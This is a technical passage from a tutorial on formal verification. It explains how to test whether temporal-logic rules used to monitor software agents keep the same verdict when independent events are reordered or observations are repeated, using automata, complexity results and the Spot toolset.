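The check for a pair (a, b) involves only those two events and the automaton's transitions, so it doesn't depend on which other pairs the designer has declared independent. The lemma guarantees that pairs that are harmless separately are also harmless in combination, even though one swap can bring together two events that were apart before. If a chain of swaps changes the verdict, a single swap in the chain changes it, and that swap involves only one pair.

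A tester can therefore check every pair of different events once, before anyone declares which events are independent, and record which pairs would fail. One of the three running examples, the budget rule, allows at most two external emails.

| Pair | Log-order rule | Hand-over rule | Budget rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| r and e | fails: accepts er, rejects re | passes | passes |
| r and h | passes | fails: accepts hre, rejects rhe | passes |
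| h and e | passes | fails: accepts reh, rejects rhe | passes |

A rule is closed under a declaration exactly when none of its failing pairs is declared independent. So the largest independence relation under which a rule is closed consists of all the pairs that pass. For the hand-over rule, this relation contains only the pair r and e, which matches the declaration. For the log-order rule, it contains the other two pairs. An event that never changes the state cannot belong to a failing pair, so skipping the pairs that contain it often saves considerable testing. In the budget rule, only e changes the state, so the rule is closed under every declaration.

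Peled and colleagues describe an iterative procedure for model checking. When their algorithm finds a failing pair, the user marks the two events as dependent and runs it again, repeating until the property is closed. This produces a minimal dependency relation. On finite logs, the argument above shows that the order in which the algorithm finds the pairs doesn't affect the result, because every failing pair has to become dependent, and marking one pair as dependent doesn't change whether any other pair fails.

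When some entries in the declaration are in doubt, the list also shows from a single pass which doubts matter, so a tester doesn't have to test the rule twice, once with the doubtful pairs dependent and once with them independent. Of the three rules for the Coder and the Tester, only the ban on parser edits before the package is installed has the doubtful pair, c2 and t2, on its list, so that rule is the only reason to read the install script. A passing pair is not evidence that its two events are independent, though. For example, r and h pass under the log-order rule even though they are dependent. The list shows which swaps leave a verdict unchanged, but whether the swapped log could have occurred depends on the tools and the agents.

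### The general construction

Peled and colleagues designed their own algorithm for a wider class of equivalences. It searches for two logs that differ by exactly one permitted swap, where the rule accepts the first and rejects the second. By the lemma, the rule is closed if and only if no such pair exists.

A finite automaton can check each condition by reading both logs together, one entry from each at a time. The automaton for the swap starts in a state called "before" and stays there as long as the two entries match. If the first log shows a and the second shows b, and the two are independent, it moves to a halfway state that records them. The next entries must be b in the first log and a in the second. The automaton then moves to the state "after", where the entries must match until the end. It rejects any other combination. The other two automata are copies of the rule. One reads the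 first log, and the other reads the second with its accepting and rejecting states exchanged.

The product automaton runs all three at once, and its states are combinations of theirs. It accepts two logs when all three components accept. An emptiness check then searches the graph of combined states for a reachable accepting state. For the log-order rule, the search finds one after two steps.

| Entries read (first log, second log) | Swap automaton | Rule on first log | Rule on second log |
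|---|---|---|---|
| none | before | N | N |
| e, r | halfway | N | R |
| r, e | after | R | V |

The first log, *er*, ends in an accepting state and the second, *re*, ends in a rejecting one, so the product is not empty. The path the search took is the witness.

For a deterministic rule with *n* states, the product has on the order of *n*² states, and the search takes time proportional to its size. Peled and colleagues therefore give a bound of O(*n*²), treating the size of the swap automaton as a constant. With forty kinds of event, all independent of one another, the swap automaton has 1,560 halfway states, so that constant is not small. The state-by-state test is faster once the rule's automaton is minimal, because it needs only one comparison per state and pair of independent events. A rule with 100 states and forty kinds of event needs at most 78,000 comparisons, which a laptop finishes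 in well under a second. The product is more general, because replacing the swap automaton with one that recognises a different small change, such as the repetition of an entry, gives an exact test for another kind of closure.

### Nondeterministic rules and the PSPACE bound

A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states for the same event, and it accepts a log if at least one run ends in an accepting state. Rules in this form can be much shorter than deterministic ones, and tools that translate LTL formulas usually produce them. The third condition is difficult to check because showing that the automaton rejects a log requires ruling out every run. The tester must therefore track the set of all states the automaton could be in. With *n* states there are up to 2ⁿ such sets, and the time bound of Peled and colleagues rises to O(*n*·2ⁿ).

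Memory is less of a problem than time. A search can guess the two logs one entry at a time and store only its current position, which is a state of the swap automaton, a state of the rule and a set of states. This takes memory proportional to *n*. A theorem by Walter Savitch shows that the search can be done without guessing, using at most the square of that memory. The closure problem is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input size, however long it takes.

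Peled and colleagues also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning that every problem in PSPACE can be translated into it efficiently. Their proof starts from the question of whether a nondeterministic automaton accepts every log or every log except a single one, which begins with ab, where a and b are independent events. If the automaton accepts every log, its rule is closed. If it rejects one log ab*w*, where *w* is the rest of the log, it still accepts ba*w*, so the rule is not closed. An algorithm for closure would therefore answer the original question from the same input.

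The question is hard because many small deterministic automata can together check a log that records a computation step by step. Wehar (2025) describes the standard way to do this in *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness*. One automaton follows the machine's internal state, while others each watch a piece of its memory and check that whatever the machine reads there is what it last wrote. A log satisfies all of them only if it records a correct computation that ends in acceptance. Wehar credits Dexter Kozen with showing in 1977 that deciding whether any log satisfies every automaton in such a collection is PSPACE-complete.

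A nondeterministic automaton can instead pick one of the checkers at the start and accept if that checker finds an error. It then rejects only flawless records of an accepting computation. A deterministic machine on a fixed input produces at most one such record, and with a suitable encoding the record begins with ab. Testing this automaton for closure would therefore show whether the machine accepts. Two kinds of event are enough for the encoding, so a small alphabet doesn't make the problem easy.

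### What the bound means for small rule sets

The bound is for the worst case, and most rules for agents are small. A nondeterministic automaton with ten states converts to a deterministic one with at most 1,024, which is still trivial to test. With thirty states the limit is over a billion, but many automata stay far below it, so it makes sense to try the conversion and see how large the result is. The diamond check is worth applying to the nondeterministic automaton first. In Bérard and colleagues' version, the check requires that whenever reading ab can lead from one state to another, reading ba can too. A pass proves closure without any conversion, though the rule may still be closed if the check fails.

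An operator will usually have several rules, all of which a log must satisfy. If each rule is closed, so is the combination, because each rule gives the same verdict on every ordering of a trace. Rules that all pass separately therefore need no combined test. A combination can also be closed when its individual rules are not. If reads and emails are independent, "no email after a read" and "no read after an email" both fail the test, but together they forbid any log that contains both events, and that combined rule is closed. An operator who rejected each rule separately would therefore discard a sound pair.

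Testing a combination of rules requires the product of their automata. The PSPACE bound becomes relevant here even though each rule is deterministic, because the small checkers in the hardness proof are also deterministic rules. Together they accept either no logs, which is a set closed under swapping, or a single log beginning with ab, which is not. For a fixed number of rules, the test takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with that number. Ten rules of four states each can produce 1,048,576 combined states, which is manageable, while twenty can produce about 1.1 trillion.

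It makes sense to start by testing the combination of the rules that failed separately. Only the pairs on those rules' lists need checking, since a pair that passes every rule also passes the combination. If the combination is closed, so is the whole set. If it is not, adding one of the remaining rules may still make the set closed. For instance, the log-order rule becomes closed when combined with a ban on all external email.

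## Testing temporal-logic rules and runs without end

The one-swap lemma applies to finite logs, but LTL formulas are normally evaluated on infinite ones. Infinite logs suit services that run until someone stops them. A rule such as "every hand-over eventually gets an acknowledgement" is also either true or false on an infinite log, whereas a finite log that ends with a hand-over pending leaves the verdict open. A run that ends can be treated as infinite if the modeller adds an "ended" event that repeats forever and depends on every other event.

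### Why finitely many swaps are not enough

The rule "infinitely often, two reads in a row" is G F(r ∧ X r) in LTL. As before, r and e are independent. No finite number of swaps changes the rule's verdict, because the swaps rearrange only a finite beginning of the log and the verdict depends only on what keeps happening after that. A test that checks only single swaps would therefore pass the rule.

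The rule is not closed, though. The log (re)^ω, which repeats re forever, never has two reads in a row, but (rre)^ω has them in every repetition. These two logs are trace equivalent under the definition for endless logs, which Peled and colleagues call the limit extension. It requires every finite beginning of either log to extend to a log that is trace equivalent to some finite beginning of the other.

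Finite logs that contain only reads and emails are equivalent when they have the same number of each. The first *k* repetitions of re in (re)^ω contain *k* reads and *k* emails. Adding *k* reads gives the same counts as *k* repetitions of rre. In the other direction, adding *k* emails to *k* repetitions of rre gives the same counts as 2*k* repetitions of re. Every shorter beginning extends to one of these, so the condition holds in both directions.

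Neither direction is enough alone. For example, one log might contain only endless emails, and a second might contain a single read followed by endless emails. Any beginning of the first log, with a read added at its end, is a rearrangement of a beginning of the second. The reverse fails because the first log never contains a read. An equivalent log may delay an event for any finite time, but it must still include that event.

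### One swap in each of infinitely many blocks

Peled and colleagues prove that a tester needs to compare only pairs of endless logs that divide into matching finite blocks, where each block of the second log is either the same as its partner or differs from it by one swap of adjacent independent events. A rule fails closure exactly when it gives different verdicts on the two logs of some such pair. The theorem holds for every rule that a finite automaton can recognise on endless logs, which includes every LTL formula.

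For the rule about two reads, we can divide (re)^ω into blocks of rere. Swapping the first two events in every block turns (rere)^ω into (erre)^ω. The rule rejects the first log and accepts the second, so this pair is a witness.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that between any two equivalent endless logs there is a middle log that matches each of them block by block, up to rearrangement within blocks. The original pair shows why a middle log can be necessary. After the third event, no beginning of (re)^ω has the same numbers of reads and emails as a beginning of (rre)^ω, so the two logs don't divide into equivalent blocks. But both match this log, in which the runs of reads and emails keep doubling:

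re re rree rrrreeee …

The blocks shown are rearrangements of re, re, rere, rererere and so on, which make up (re)^ω. The same run can also be divided into rer, err, eerrrr and so on. These blocks are rearrangements of rre, rre, rrerre and so on, which make up (rre)^ω.

The second step relies on the automaton's finite memory. If the rule is not closed, there are equivalent finite stretches *u* and *v* for which either *xuyz*^ω and *xvyz*^ω get different verdicts, where only *z* repeats, or *x*(*uy*)^ω and *x*(*vy*)^ω do. As in the one-swap lemma, we can choose *u* and *v* to differ by a single swap, so a rule that is not closed always has a witness with either one swap in the whole log or the same swap in every turn of a loop. In the example, *x* is empty, *u* is re, *v* is er and *y* is re.

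The theorem can fail for rules that need more than finite memory. One example is the rule that accepts exactly the logs reachable from (re)^ω in finitely many rounds of swaps, with at most one swap per block in each round. No finite automaton can recognise this rule. It passes the block test but is not closed, because each round moves an event by at most one place, so no fixed number of rounds turns (re)^ω into the middle log above.

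### From a formula to a search for a loop

A Büchi automaton is a finite automaton that reads endless logs. It accepts a log if at least one run on that log visits accepting states infinitely often. Every LTL formula can be translated into a Büchi automaton. As in the finite case, the closure test combines three automata that read two logs together.

- The automaton for the formula reads the first log.
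- The automaton for the formula's negation reads the second log.
- The swap automaton checks that the logs differ by at most one swap per block.

*Synthesis of Distributed Control and Communication Schemes from Global LTL Specifications* (Chen, Ding and Belta, 2011) describes a swap automaton with a home state and one other state for each ordered pair of independent events. It works like the version for finite logs, except that it returns to the home state after each swap and can then begin another. It accepts if it visits the home state infinitely often.

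The check searches the product of the three automata for a reachable loop on which each automaton passes through an accepting state. If there is no such loop, the rule is closed. Otherwise, the path to the loop and the loop itself give the two logs of a witness.

For the rule about two reads, the first automaton only has to count the latest consecutive reads, up to two, and its accepting state is "two". The automaton for the negation guesses a moment after which no double read will occur, and its run breaks off if a double read follows. All its states after the guess are accepting. Here it makes the guess at the start.

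| Entries read (first log, second log) | Swap automaton | Reads in a row, first log | Latest event, second log |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | home | none | not a read |
| e, r | halfway | none | a read |
| r, e | home | one | not a read |
| r, r | home | two (accepting) | a read |
| e, e | home | none | not a read |

The last row has the same states as the first, so the four steps form a loop. The first log is (erre)^ω, which satisfies the rule, and the second is (rere)^ω, which violates it.

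The algorithm box of Chen and colleagues has an error in its third step that any implementation needs to correct. The step builds the automaton for the second log from the rule instead of its negation, although their text describes it correctly. As printed, the algorithm would fail every rule that at least one log satisfies, because an accepted log paired with itself would count as a witness against the rule. Chen and colleagues used the test to divide a task among miniature robot cars. If the task formula is closed, each car can carry out its own part of one satisfying log, and any interleaving of the parts fulfils the task.

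The diamond check, which compares the states reached after ab and after ba, cannot replace this search in general. On endless logs the verdict depends on the states a run passes through, and a swap can change those even if both orders end in the same state. An example adapted from Chaturvedi and Gelderie has four states, which record whether the numbers of reads and emails so far are odd or even. From every state, re and er lead to the same state, so the automaton passes the check. But as a Büchi automaton with "both even" as its accepting state, it accepts r(rere)^ω, whose run returns to "both even" once in every loop, and rejects r(erre)^ω, whose run never returns there.

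The check remains exact for deterministic weak automata, in which no loop contains both accepting and rejecting states. Chaturvedi and Gelderie show that the minimal automaton of this type for a closed rule has the diamond property. Conversely, if the automaton has the diamond property, the rule is closed. The run on the middle log keeps reaching states from the runs on both equivalent logs, so all three runs end up among the same mutually reachable states, which are all accepting or all rejecting. Safety rules have automata of this type because a run never leaves the violated state. The results for the log-order, hand-over and budget rules therefore hold on endless logs too.

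### Why polynomial memory is enough

The Büchi automaton for a formula of length *n* can have exponentially many states in *n*, but Peled and colleagues show that the closure test is in PSPACE because the search never has to store the whole automaton. Each state essentially lists which parts of the formula must hold from that point on, which takes memory proportional to *n*. As with finite logs, the search can guess its path and store only its current position. To find a loop, it also stores a copy of its position at some accepting state, and it succeeds if it later returns there.

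Negating a formula φ adds only one symbol, giving ¬φ. A rule given directly as a nondeterministic Büchi automaton is harder to negate, as in the finite case. Peled and colleagues negate it with a construction by Shmuel Safra. Storing a state of the resulting automaton takes memory of order *n* log *n*, so the test remains in PSPACE.

The test is also PSPACE-hard. The proof starts from the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any log at all satisfies a formula φ and which is already PSPACE-complete. Given φ and two independent events a and b, form the rule

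a ∧ X b ∧ X X φ,

which requires a first, b second, and φ from the third position onwards. If no log satisfies φ, this rule rejects everything and is therefore closed. If some log *w* satisfies φ, the rule accepts ab*w* and rejects ba*w*, so it is not closed. A closure test would thus decide satisfiability. Peled and colleagues also cite a stronger result by Anca Muscholl, who proved that the closure problem remains PSPACE-complete even for Büchi automata that have the diamond property.

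### Tools that supply the parts

The open-source toolset Spot (2026) has nearly everything the test needs. *Teaching LTL and ω-automata with Spot* (Duret-Lutz, 2026) describes it as mature software for research and verification. Spot can translate formulas into automata, build products and search for accepting loops, and most of its algorithms are available from the command line and from Python. Version 2.16, released on 3 September 2026, added the command autwords, which lists accepted logs made of a finite beginning and a repeated loop, the same form as a witness. The release notes don't mention a command for trace closure, so the tester has to supply the swap automaton.

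One way to supply it is to write the whole test as a single formula. Give every event two copies, such as r₁ for a read in the first log and r₂ for a read in the second, and add a marker m that is true at the second half of a swap. With r and e as the only independent pair, the swap condition is

¬m ∧ G(m → X ¬m) ∧ G(¬m → (same ∧ X ¬m) ∨ (r₁ ∧ e₂ ∧ X(m ∧ e₁ ∧ r₂)) ∨ (e₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ X(m ∧ r₁ ∧ e₂))),

where "same" stands for "both logs show the same event here". The tester combines this with φ written in the first copies, ¬φ written in the second, and the requirement that each log has exactly one event at every position. The rule is closed exactly when the combined formula is unsatisfiable. Spot's command ltlfilt has a satisfiability option, and version 2.16 rewrote the function behind it to construct the automaton only as the search needs it. Each further independent pair adds two clauses.

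Owl, another library for automata on endless logs, offers Java and C interfaces, but its latest release dates from October 2021.

### Rules about states and swaps of actions

In the examples so far, the formula and the swaps both refer to events. Many rules instead refer to states, the conditions that hold between events, while the swaps still exchange events. Suppose a client must receive an email before anyone opens a confidential file. Let p mean "someone has opened the file" and q mean "the client has received an email", so that the rule is G(p → q). The action r makes p true, and the action e makes q true. If both start out false, the order er satisfies the rule because q becomes true first, while re violates it by passing through a state where only p holds.

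An exact test requires knowing which states the program can reach, since an action's effect can depend on the state. But closure is supposed to save the work of exploring those states in model checking. Peled and colleagues propose an approximation called conformance closure. For each action, the tester extracts from the program text a table of all the ways the action might change the conditions' truth values. A sequence of truth values conforms to a sequence of actions if every step appears in the table for the corresponding action. The rule fails if two equivalent action sequences have conforming sequences of truth values on which the formula gives different verdicts.

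The automaton for this check reads four sequences together and combines five components:

1. The first sequence of truth values satisfies the formula.
2. The second sequence of truth values violates the formula.
3. The two action sequences differ by at most one swap per block.
4. The first action sequence conforms with the first sequence of truth values.
5. The second action sequence conforms with the second sequence of truth values.

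In Peled and colleagues' printed list, the second component tests for satisfaction. This is an error because the check looks for different verdicts. The conformance components can grow exponentially with the number of conditions, but a search can construct their states as needed, so the problem stays in PSPACE.

A rule that passes is safe to treat as closed, provided the tables leave out no possible effect. A failure may be a false alarm, because the truth values that the tables allow may never occur in practice. For an agent whose actions have uncertain outcomes, false alarms could be very common. Suppose a test run can leave "the tests pass" either true or false, and the rule is that the tests eventually pass. An endless series of test runs is then consistent both with the tests eventually passing and with their never passing, so the check reports a failure even though no actions were reordered.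 Using separate event names for passed and failed runs removes this false alarm. The starting truth values also have to be fixed, or the check may compare two runs that began differently.

### Witnesses that the system cannot produce

Even when a rule refers only to events, the test covers every sequence over the alphabet, including ones the system could never produce. The log-order rule fails the closure test because it gives re and er different verdicts. But suppose agent B has no external email until the first hand-over, and agent A loses access to confidential files at that hand-over. Every read then comes before the hand-over and every email after it, so no possible log has a read next to an email. The rule still fails the test, even though its verdict on this system's logs never depends on the order of independent events.

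Chen and colleagues call their method conservative for a related reason. It stops without a plan when the task formula is not closed, even though the robots might have one whose interleavings all satisfy the task.

A tester who knows such restrictions can write them as a second formula ψ and test φ ∧ ψ instead of φ. If ψ is closed, φ ∧ ψ is closed exactly when φ gives the same verdict on any two equivalent logs that satisfy ψ. In the example, ψ states that every read comes before the first hand-over and every email after it. This formula is closed because h depends on both r and e. Combined with ψ, the log-order rule accepts only logs that have no reads or no emails, and this combination is closed. The result relies on the access controls working as described, so a tester should leave ψ out if the monitor is meant to detect their failure.

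### Verdicts on a finite beginning

A monitor only ever has a finite beginning *u* of an endless log. Leucker uses three verdicts: "satisfied" if all endless continuations of *u* satisfy the rule, "violated" if none do, and "inconclusive" if only some do.

If a rule φ is trace-closed, equivalent beginnings get the same verdict. To prove this, let *u* and *v* be equivalent beginnings, and let σ be any endless log. Any finite beginning of *u*σ extends to *us*, where *s* is some finite beginning of σ. The swaps that turn *u* into *v* also turn *us* into *vs*, which is a beginning of *v*σ. The same argument works with *u* and *v* exchanged, so *u*σ and *v*σ are equivalent endless logs. Since φ is closed, either both satisfy it or neither does. This holds for every σ, so *u* and *v* have the same acceptable continuations and therefore the same verdict. Leucker proves the corresponding result for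 monitors built from a logic of traces, but the argument here needs only closure. The usual monitor construction therefore works for an ordinary LTL formula that has passed the closure test.

The converse is false. The rule "two reads in a row occur infinitely often" is not closed, but every finite log is inconclusive for it, because any log can continue with infinitely many double reads or with none. The monitor therefore gives equivalent logs the same verdict, and the rule's failure to be closed matters only to tools that reason about endless runs.

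The converse does hold for safety rules. If an endless log α breaks a safety rule, some finite beginning *u* of α already violates it. Any equivalent log β has a beginning equivalent to an extension of *u*. That extension also violates the rule, so if equivalent beginnings get the same verdict, β breaks the rule too.

An operator who cares only about the monitor can test it directly. Leucker's construction produces a minimal deterministic machine that reads a finite log and outputs one of the three verdicts. The one-swap lemma applies to this machine, so equivalent logs always get the same verdict if and only if the machine passes the diamond check. In the worst case the machine is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but the machines for the three running examples have only three or four states. The machine for "infinitely often two reads in a row" has a single state, which always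 outputs "inconclusive".

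## Testing whether repeated observations change the verdict

The tests so far compare logs that differ in the order of events. Two logs of the same activity can also differ in how often they record the same observation. Suppose a monitor checks an agent's network access at intervals instead of receiving events. It might record "off, off, off, on" if it checks every second, and "off, on" if it checks every three seconds. The agent did the same thing in both cases, so the verdict should be the same.

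### Collapsing repetitions

Two logs are stutter equivalent if shortening every run of identical letters to one letter makes the logs the same. For example, hrreh and hhrehh both shorten to hreh. The log hrerh is not equivalent to them, because an email separates its two reads. In an endless log, only finite runs shorten, so a log that ends in an infinite run of emails keeps that run. *Stuttering Equivalence and Stuttering Invariance* (Merz, 2026) gives the endless logs (abbccca)^ω and (aaaabc)^ω as an equivalent pair, since both shorten to (abc)^ω. A rule is stutter-closed if it gives the same verdict on any two stutter-equivalent logs.

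This is a sensible requirement when each letter describes a state that lasts for some time. In *Stuttering Steps*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport compares such a log to a video of the system. A faster frame rate shows the same state on more frames, but the result is still a valid video of the same system, so it should satisfy the specification too. The comparison assumes that every state the system reaches appears on at least one frame. A monitor that polls too slowly can miss a short period of network access, and stutter closure doesn't help with that.

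The requirement is wrong when each letter is an event, because a rule that limits the number of emails has to count two identical emails in a row as two. If a faulty log collector sometimes writes one email twice, the remedy is to give each email an identifier and remove duplicates before the monitor reads the log. A limit on emails can be stutter-closed when it refers to states. If each snapshot shows how many emails B has sent so far, the rule "the number never exceeds two" gives the same verdict however often the monitor checks.

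### The test on an automaton

Peled and colleagues observe that single repetitions generate stutter equivalence. Any two equivalent finite logs are connected by a chain in which each step turns *u*a*v* into *u*aa*v* or the reverse. The proof of the one-swap lemma therefore applies here too, with single repetitions in place of swaps. In a minimal, complete deterministic automaton, the rule is stutter-closed exactly when, for every state q and every letter a,

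δ(q, a) = δ(q, aa).

In a drawing of the automaton, every arrow labelled *a* must lead to a state that has a loop labelled *a*. The test takes one comparison for each pairing of a state with a kind of event, so a rule with 100 states and 40 kinds of event needs 4,000 comparisons.

The log-order rule passes. A read takes its automaton from N to R, where further reads change nothing, and an email takes it from R to V, which it never leaves. The hand-over rule also passes, because each of its three steps leads to a state where repeating the same event has no effect. The budget rule fails because its automaton counts emails and enters the violated state at the third.

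| Emails so far | After e | After ee | Same state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | no |
| 1 | 2 | 3 (violated) | no |
| 2 | 3 (violated) | 3 (violated) | yes |
| 3 (violated) | 3 (violated) | 3 (violated) | yes |

The second row gives an example in which repeating an observation changes the verdict. One email leads to state "1". From there, one more email leads to acceptance and two more lead to rejection, so the rule accepts ee and rejects eee.

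Stutter closure and trace closure are independent. Filling all four cells of the table below requires one more rule, "the second event is an email" (X e in LTL). It has neither property, because it accepts re but rejects rre, which repeats the read, and er, which swaps the two events.

| | Stutter-closed | Not stutter-closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace-closed** | Hand-over rule | Budget rule (ee and eee differ) |
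| **Not trace-closed** | Log-order rule (er and re differ) | "The second event is an email" (re differs from rre and from er) |

A rule that passes both tests also gives the same verdict after any mixture of swaps and repetitions, because each step is one or the other, so the combination does not need a separate test.

On endless logs, a pass still proves stutter closure for any deterministic Büchi automaton. Repeating an observation finitely many times only keeps the automaton longer in a state it visits anyway, so it can't affect which states recur forever. A failure is conclusive for safety rules, whose minimal automata have no redundant states. For other rules on endless logs, a failure may come from how the automaton was built, so the tester needs one of the more general checks described below.

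### Lamport's argument against "next"

Lamport introduced invariance under stuttering in *What Good Is Temporal Logic?* (1983) and described the puzzle behind it in *Verification and Specification of Concurrent Programs* (1993). Suppose one program adds 1 to x in a single step, and a lower-level program loads x, adds 1 and stores the result. The second should count as a correct implementation of the first, but it takes more steps, and x doesn't change during some of them.

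His example is a clock that shows hours and minutes. A typical run is 11:23, 11:24, 11:25. A clock that also shows seconds should satisfy the same specification, since a reader can ignore the seconds. But ignoring them turns 11:23:57, 11:23:58, 11:23:59, 11:24:00 into 11:23, 11:23, 11:23, 11:24. If the specification uses "next" to require the minutes to change at every step, the clock with seconds violates it.

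The same could happen to a rule for an agent. Someone might write the rule for a monitor that takes one snapshot a minute, and later increase the rate or add a second agent's state to each snapshot. Whenever only the second agent changes, the first agent's state repeats, so a rule that uses "next" to talk about the first agent may give a different verdict.

Pnueli's original logic, as Lamport describes it, had "always" and "eventually" but not "next", and all its formulas are stutter-closed. It was too weak for writing full specifications, so researchers added operators including "until" and "next". Adding "until" alone keeps every formula stutter-closed, because φ U ψ has the same truth value at an observation and at its repetition whenever φ and ψ both do. The same holds for G and F, so any formula without X is stutter-closed. The formulas for the log-order and hand-over rules contain only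 G, F and Boolean operators, so these rules are stutter-closed, and no automaton is needed to check this. The budget rule is not stutter-closed, so no formula without X can express it.

Peled and Wilke proved the converse in *Stutter-invariant temporal properties are expressible without the next-time operator* (1997): every stutter-closed property that LTL can express has a formula without X. Giving up "next" therefore loses no expressive power when the letters are snapshots and the rule ought to be stutter-closed. However, the formula can become much longer. Their translation can lengthen a formula with *n* propositions by a factor of about 4ⁿ, which exceeds a million for ten propositions. In *A Note on a Question of Peled and Wilke Regarding Stutter-Invariant LTL* (2000), Kousha Etessami reports a later translation whose factor is *n* to a power proportional to the nesting depth of X, a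 large improvement for formulas with little nesting.

### Formulas that contain "next" and are still stutter-closed

Forbidding X guarantees stutter closure, but it also excludes many formulas that would pass the test. Păun and Chechik, in *Events in Linear-Time Properties*, study formulas about the moment when a condition changes, which they call an edge. One of their examples is a robot that may drop items only on the table. Let "hold" be true while the robot holds an item, and "table" while its arm is above the table. The rule is

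G((hold ∧ X ¬hold) → table).

The part in the inner brackets is true only at the last snapshot before the robot lets go. Repeating an earlier snapshot cannot create a drop, because "hold" has the same value in both copies. If the last snapshot before the drop repeats, only the second copy counts as a drop, and "table" has the same value in both, so the verdict stays the same. A rule that an agent may gain network access only while an approval is in force has the same form.

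Păun and Chechik prove more generally that if A, B and C are stutter-closed, then so are G((¬A ∧ X A) → (X B ∨ C)) and the corresponding formula with "eventually". A rule's author can often use such patterns to establish closure by reading the formula, without building an automaton.

The theorem of Peled and Wilke implies that the robot rule also has a version without "next". One such version is ¬F(*p* ∧ (*p* U ¬hold)), where *p* stands for "hold and not table". It forbids the robot to hold an item away from the table and keep doing so until it lets go. The version with "next" is arguably easier to recognise as a rule about dropping.

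The formula for an edge is true in the last snapshot before the change. Another rule for the robot is that after putting an object down it must not hold another until a sensor is on. The formula G((hold ∧ X ¬hold) → (¬hold U sensor)) is wrong because it applies ¬hold U sensor while the robot still holds the first object. Adding an X after the arrow applies it from the next snapshot, which gives G((hold ∧ X ¬hold) → X(¬hold U sensor)).

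Păun and Chechik examined over 500 temporal formulas that other researchers had collected and found almost no use of "next". They attribute this to the mistaken belief that no formula containing it can be stutter-closed. In their own work on the Production Cell system, 10 of 14 properties needed edges. The usual substitute is an extra variable that signals a change, but with several processes that variable can stay true for longer than the edge itself, which changes the rule's meaning.

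Lamport's own specification language compares the present and next values of variables, but it is compatible with this because each step has the form "either this change happens or the variables stay the same". He objects to formulas that forbid the second possibility.

### Practical checks for formulas

A formula that contains X may or may not be stutter-closed, so a tool has to test it. Spot used to remove every X with Etessami's translation, then check whether the new formula was equivalent to the original. This was slow because the new formulas were often very large. In *Practical Stutter-Invariance Checks for ω-Regular Languages*, Michaud and Duret-Lutz replaced the translation with operations on automata.

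One operation shortens logs. Wherever the automaton can read the letter *a* twice in a row, going from state *x* through *y* to *z*, the operation adds a direct transition on *a* from *x* to *z*. The enlarged automaton accepts every log the original accepted, plus every log obtained by removing repetitions from those logs. The opposite operation lengthens logs by adding loops that let a letter repeat. Michaud and Duret-Lutz implemented this in two ways. The first copies each state once for every letter that leads into it and puts a loop on each copy. The second adds an extra state with a loop beside a transition only where neither end of the transition already has a suitable loop. The new loops don't count towards acceptance, because otherwise a letter could repeat forever.

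Earlier methods applied both operations to the rule's automaton and checked whether the result overlapped with the automaton for the rule's negation. Michaud and Duret-Lutz show that one operation is enough if the tool applies it to both automata. If a rule is not stutter-closed, it gives different verdicts on some log and a copy of that log with repetitions added. Shortening then makes both automata accept the shorter log, so they overlap. If the rule is stutter-closed, shortening adds no logs to either automaton, so they remain disjoint. The budget rule rejects eee followed by endless hand-overs, but shortening turns this log into ee followed by endless hand-overs, which the rule accepts.

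The two operations and the two ways of lengthening give seven possible checks. Michaud and Duret-Lutz first timed them on three sets of 500 random formulas, all containing X. With one proposition, the old translation took 0.32 seconds and the new checks took about 0.6. With two propositions, the old translation took 40.62 seconds and the new checks about 1.9. With three, the old translation ran out of memory after 80 minutes, while the new checks took about 6 seconds. In the three sets, 234, 162 and 112 formulas were stutter-closed, so a ban on X would have excluded many acceptable formulas, at least among random ones.

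The seven checks took nearly equal times because most of the time went to building the automata for the rule and its negation. A second experiment excluded that step and timed only the rest of each check on 40,000 random formulas with one to four propositions.

| Check | Total time | Median per formula |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten both automata | 7.3 s | 39 µs |
| Shorten the rule's automaton, then lengthen with extra states | 10.2 s | 55 µs |
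| Lengthen the rule's automaton with extra states, then shorten | 11.0 s | 57 µs |
| Lengthen both automata with extra states | 11.7 s | 64 µs |
| Shorten the rule's automaton, then lengthen with copied states | 34.9 s | 135 µs |
| Lengthen the rule's automaton with copied states, then shorten | 45.8 s | 162 µs |
| Lengthen both automata with copied states | 59.4 s | 208 µs |

Shortening both automata was fastest, probably because it adds no states, and Michaud and Duret-Lutz made it Spot's default. Agent rules differ from random formulas, but many also mention only a few kinds of event, and only those kinds need propositions. Unlike trace closure, stutter closure can be checked with an existing command, `ltlfilt --stutter-invariant`. Spot recognises formulas without X immediately and builds automata only for the rest.

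The command treats every combination of truth values as a possible letter, including one where r and e are both true. If each letter is a single event, the tester should add the requirement that no two events hold at once and test it together with the rule. This requirement can be written without X and is stutter-closed, so it cannot cause a failure.

### Agents sampled at different rates

With several agents, a snapshot may combine observations that the monitor made at different times. Suppose the monitor polls agent A every second and agent B every ten seconds, and each snapshot in the log records the latest known state of both as two digits. The first digit is 1 if A has read a confidential file, and the second is 1 if B has sent an external email. If B sends its email and A reads the file two seconds later, the log may be 00, 10, 11, because the monitor detected A's change first. If the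 monitor had polled B every second too, the log would have been 00, 01, 11.

These two logs are projectively equivalent, which means that each agent's part, taken separately, shortens to the same sequence of states in both logs. A's part is 0, 1, 1 in the first log and 0, 0, 1 in the second, and both shorten to 0, 1. B's part also shortens to the same sequence in both logs. The logs are not stutter equivalent, since neither contains a repetition. A rule is projectively closed if it gives projectively equivalent logs the same verdict.

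Peled and colleagues show that small steps also generate this equivalence. Each step either repeats a whole entry or moves one agent's change of state by one entry. For example, delaying A's change in 00, 10, 11 gives 00, 00, 11, and then bringing B's change forward gives 00, 01, 11. As in the other tests, a tester can compare the states that a minimal automaton reaches on the sequences before and after each kind of step. For LTL formulas, the tester divides the propositions among the agents and applies the general PSPACE procedure.

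The log-order rule fails in this setting. For snapshots, it becomes

G((read ∧ ¬sent) → G ¬sent),

which forbids B's first email once A has read the file. The formula contains no X, so it is stutter-closed, but it rejects 00, 10, 11 and accepts 00, 01, 11. Even "A's file and B's email channel are never open at the same time" fails. If each opens once and then closes, the separate records are identical whether or not the two periods overlapped.

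Rules that concern each agent separately pass, as do Boolean combinations of such rules, provided each part is stutter-closed. One such combination is "either A never reads a confidential file or B never sends an external email". This rule is stricter than the log-order rule, but a monitor can check it without knowing which agent acted first.

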